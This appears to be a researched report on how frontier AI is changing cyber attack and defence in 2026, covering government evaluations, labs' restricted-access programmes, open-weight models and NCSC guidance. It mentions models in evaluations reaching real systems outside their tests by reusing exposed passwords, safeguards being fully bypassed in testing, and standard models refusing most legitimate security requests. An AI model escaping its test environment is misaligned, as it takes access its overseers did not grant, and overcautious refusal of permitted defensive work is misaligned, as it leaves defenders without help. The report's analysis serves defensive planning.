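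Other measurements show the same rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, but none in the hardest category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks models could complete, including attacks, was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Its estimate three months earlier had implied less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

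OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the rating. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic also says its latest Mythos model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

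The main limitation of the Zero Energy test for intrusion detection is that the network had no security operations centre to monitor it, only automatic protection on its machines. The test therefore measured whether a model could get through the defences, but not whether it could do so unnoticed. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. It still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could do better with a larger budget or a human partner.

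Even the fastest run took more than five hours, whereas Microsoft's detection agent has a median investigation time of 28 minutes. A SOC would have had time to respond if an early step had raised an alert and nobody had closed it. The intruder at the internet provider, by contrast, reached subscriber records in about seven minutes. Hardening a network may therefore give analysts time to react even when it doesn't keep an attacker out.

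### The same models on defensive tasks

In December 2025, AISI's first trends report found rapid improvement on defensive as well as offensive security tasks across more than 30 models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

The best models on defensive benchmarks have also been among the most capable at attack. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score on ExCyTIn-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest on CTI-REALM. AISI treats both as representative of the most capable models for attack when they were released. We would expect this if general ability drives both kinds of score, but two models are a small sample.

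Nobody seems to have measured attack and defence on a common scale, so it is impossible to say which is improving faster. A higher score on ExCyTIn-Bench can't be compared with a change from failure to success on a cyber range. A range also contains everything a model needs to win, whereas an alert may lack facts needed to judge it. Even a very skilled model can't determine whether a manager approved an unusual transfer if nobody recorded the approval. Opus 4.6, for example, led on CTI-REALM but often disagreed with CrowdStrike's analysts, whose SOC it didn't know. General progress in models may therefore raise attack scores more reliably than triage scores until organisations give their models better records.

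### How laboratories restrict access

Laboratories try to weaken the third step of the argument by giving defenders abilities they withhold from everyone else. Anthropic's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", but security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through its Cyber Verification Program. The company expanded it on 6 October 2026 and combined it with Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme that gave Mythos to organisations responsible for critical software.

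Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, all of which include the company's strongest available models. Each higher level has fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements. SOC monitoring, incident response and malware analysis need only Defense Access, which individuals can apply for, while penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

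Two of the conditions matter in a SOC. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data, which may be a problem for an organisation whose logs contain customers' personal information. By 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must also adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the stored codes that programs usually use to identify themselves to an online service. An automated triage system that uses an API key would need another way to log in. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

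OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which OpenAI split into Blue and Red tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers in the Red tier and plans to extend it to the rest of that tier. A more permissive version of GPT-6.2 is also restricted to approved users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations, the answers and assurances in an application become part of the contract, so lying about the intended use would presumably breach it.

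In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a scheme that provides subsidised access, training and support, mainly to defenders of essential services. This matters because a small water company is less likely than a bank to have staff who can apply for such a programme and use it well.

Government testers get early access as well. OpenAI gave an earlier security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Early tests let governments warn organisations about models' new abilities, but they don't by themselves improve a SOC's detectors.

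### When safeguards refuse defenders

A safeguard that blocks attackers will also block some defenders, because their requests can look the same. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of OpenAI's internal set of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. A security specialist without special access would have received almost no help with these requests from the standard model.

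The gap probably overstates the problem for a SOC, because OpenAI designed GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised vulnerability research and security testing, which resemble attacks much more than reading an alert does. OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledge milder effects on ordinary work. When it released safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warned that they might affect developers and security professionals, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce wrongful blocks on secure coding.

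There appears to be no public measurement of how often models refuse to triage alerts. One would be useful because a safeguard is more likely to react to a log that contains malicious code than to a log of routine logins, so a model could refuse most often when the attack is real. If the surrounding software treats a refusal as "nothing found", it will miss the attack. The simple remedy is to send every refused alert to an analyst and to count refusals separately from verdicts when testing a model.

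### How attackers get capable models

Restrictions work only against attackers who depend on the restricted models and cannot bypass their safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards for every malicious request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check how well the final version worked.

Other attackers avoid the laboratories' controls. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The open models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately. Their developers can't monitor this use, ban users or withdraw the models, and users can often remove the models' training to refuse harmful requests.

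In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A later joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

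If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives the best closed models a real but short-lived advantage: they can complete tasks roughly two to three times as long as open models can. If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, an open model would match it between March and June 2027. The wait could be longer, because AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

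Open models are also cheaper. A long attempt on a range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on the ranges, but an attacker looking for easy targets may prefer seventy attempts with it to one with Opus for about the same money.

The evidence therefore supports the argument within its limits, though the strongest abilities take some months to spread. AISI calls this delay preparation time, and its value depends on how defenders use it.

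### The case for the defender

Defenders can use the time before attackers have equally good models to find and repair flaws. They also know their own networks, or at least can learn them, while an intruder has to explore. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC describe how AI could greatly improve system hardening and threat detection.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government trial in which teams from nine public bodies used leading models for a month to search their published source code. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding. Some were already known and covered by other protections. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

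That is a good result for very little money, though the £32 excludes staff time, which was scarcer. Searching for flaws, like detecting intrusions, produces false alarms. The models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, so the teams had to filter out the weak ones first. Because the code was public, an attacker could have run the same search for the same price, but the government had the advantage of being able to change the code.

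*Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, a May 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is optimistic that the current round of patches will make networks safer, but warns that models may exploit flaws faster than security teams can install the fixes. There are signs of this patching. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

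### The case for the attacker

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has made the most detailed case that attackers currently gain more than defenders, which Martin (2026) sets out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He argues that automated tools are good at pursuing a goal they can check, and attackers have such a goal because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, since a quiet week can mean that a detector is working or that it has missed everything.

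Attackers can also tolerate errors more easily than defenders. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender acts on systems that people are using, and a bad firewall rule or patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to evaluate each defensive action and be accountable for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

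This reasoning is persuasive for patches and containment but less so for investigation. Searching a log changes nothing on a live system, and a mistaken search does no harm unless somebody acts on the result. The lack of a clear success signal is a greater obstacle for a triage model, which explains why so few deployments can report recall.

Another common argument is that an attacker has to succeed only once, and cheap models make many attempts affordable. In an invented example where each automated attempt has a 1% chance of getting in, a hundred independent attempts have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success.

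But the odds can shift in the defender's favor once the attacker is inside, because the defender needs to catch only one step. If the intruder needs ten more steps, and each has a 20% chance of raising an alert that somebody acts on in time, the chance of finishing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both calculations are approximate because they treat attempts and alerts as independent. In practice, a hundred tries against a patched flaw will all fail, and a detector that accepts a stolen login at one step may accept it at every step. Still, the second calculation is a good reason to invest in detection, even if models make break-ins harder to prevent.

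Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first head, told Computer Weekly that the most worrying development for now was that powerful capabilities were becoming more accessible to new actors. Horne also sees the danger in access and scale. He says AI lets people find and exploit far more long-neglected weaknesses, though it has not created new kinds of attack.

### The next year and the longer run

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders may have to test a patch, schedule downtime and find unlisted machines. As long as many old flaws remain and models keep getting better at finding them, attackers are likely to have the advantage. Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing's partners found many vulnerabilities but that the project has not yet reduced risk enough, even with about six months of privileged access.

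In the longer run, the advantage could shift to defenders. If software companies use models to find most flaws before release, attackers with equally good models will have fewer left to find. This depends on companies fixing flaws faster than they create new ones, and on customers installing the fixes. Intrusion detection would be necessary even then, because fixing software does little to stop attackers who use stolen logins.

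The evidence so far doesn't fully support either side. In September and early November, Martin reported that experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in discovered flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Both can be true, because more attackers may be using AI without the total number of attacks growing as fast as the number of known flaws. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in the AI-assisted attacks were new. For at least the next year, it seems prudent to plan for more attacks of familiar kinds, which Horne also expects.

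### What governments ask of organisations

British guidance treats AI as an addition to ordinary security work. In June 2026, the NCSC wrote that AI "won't compensate for weak security foundations", as quoted in Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named*. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

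The NCSC and its partners in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for organisations that deploy agents. According to New Business, it advises them to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the beginning. Information Security Buzz says the dangers it covers include hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, agents with more access than they need, and failures that spread from one system to another.

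DIGIT reports that NCSC guidance from August tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, since some agents only make suggestions while others can change working systems. They should then restrict the agent's access, isolate it, keep people in charge, log and monitor its actions, and have a way to shut it down in an emergency (CIR Magazine's *NCSC* gives the full list). Recent accidents support this caution. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An agent with a SOC's access to logs, accounts and containment tools could do considerable damage if it exceeded its instructions.

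Chismon suggests starting with work such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. The NCSC offers five criteria for judging riskier uses: how far an action reaches, how much impact it has, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and how easily someone can reverse the action.

These criteria work well for containment. Locking an employee's account affects one person, and a colleague can unlock it in minutes, while changing a firewall rule can affect a whole company. The criteria work less well for triage, because a closed alert may never get a second look. Yet closing an alert looks like the safest action on the list, since it touches no live system and anyone can reopen the alert. A SOC that applies the framework should therefore judge a closure by the harm a missed attack could do, and count it as reversible only if somebody regularly checks a sample of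 closed alerts.

British and American advice differs on automatic action. Chismon says that organisations can't yet rely on agents to defend them, and that the problem of making autonomous defence safe is still unsolved. The NCSC is nevertheless itself building a system of agents, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. The FBI favours automatic containment followed by human review. The two positions are easiest to reconcile for small, reversible steps that are approved in advance, as CISA recommends.
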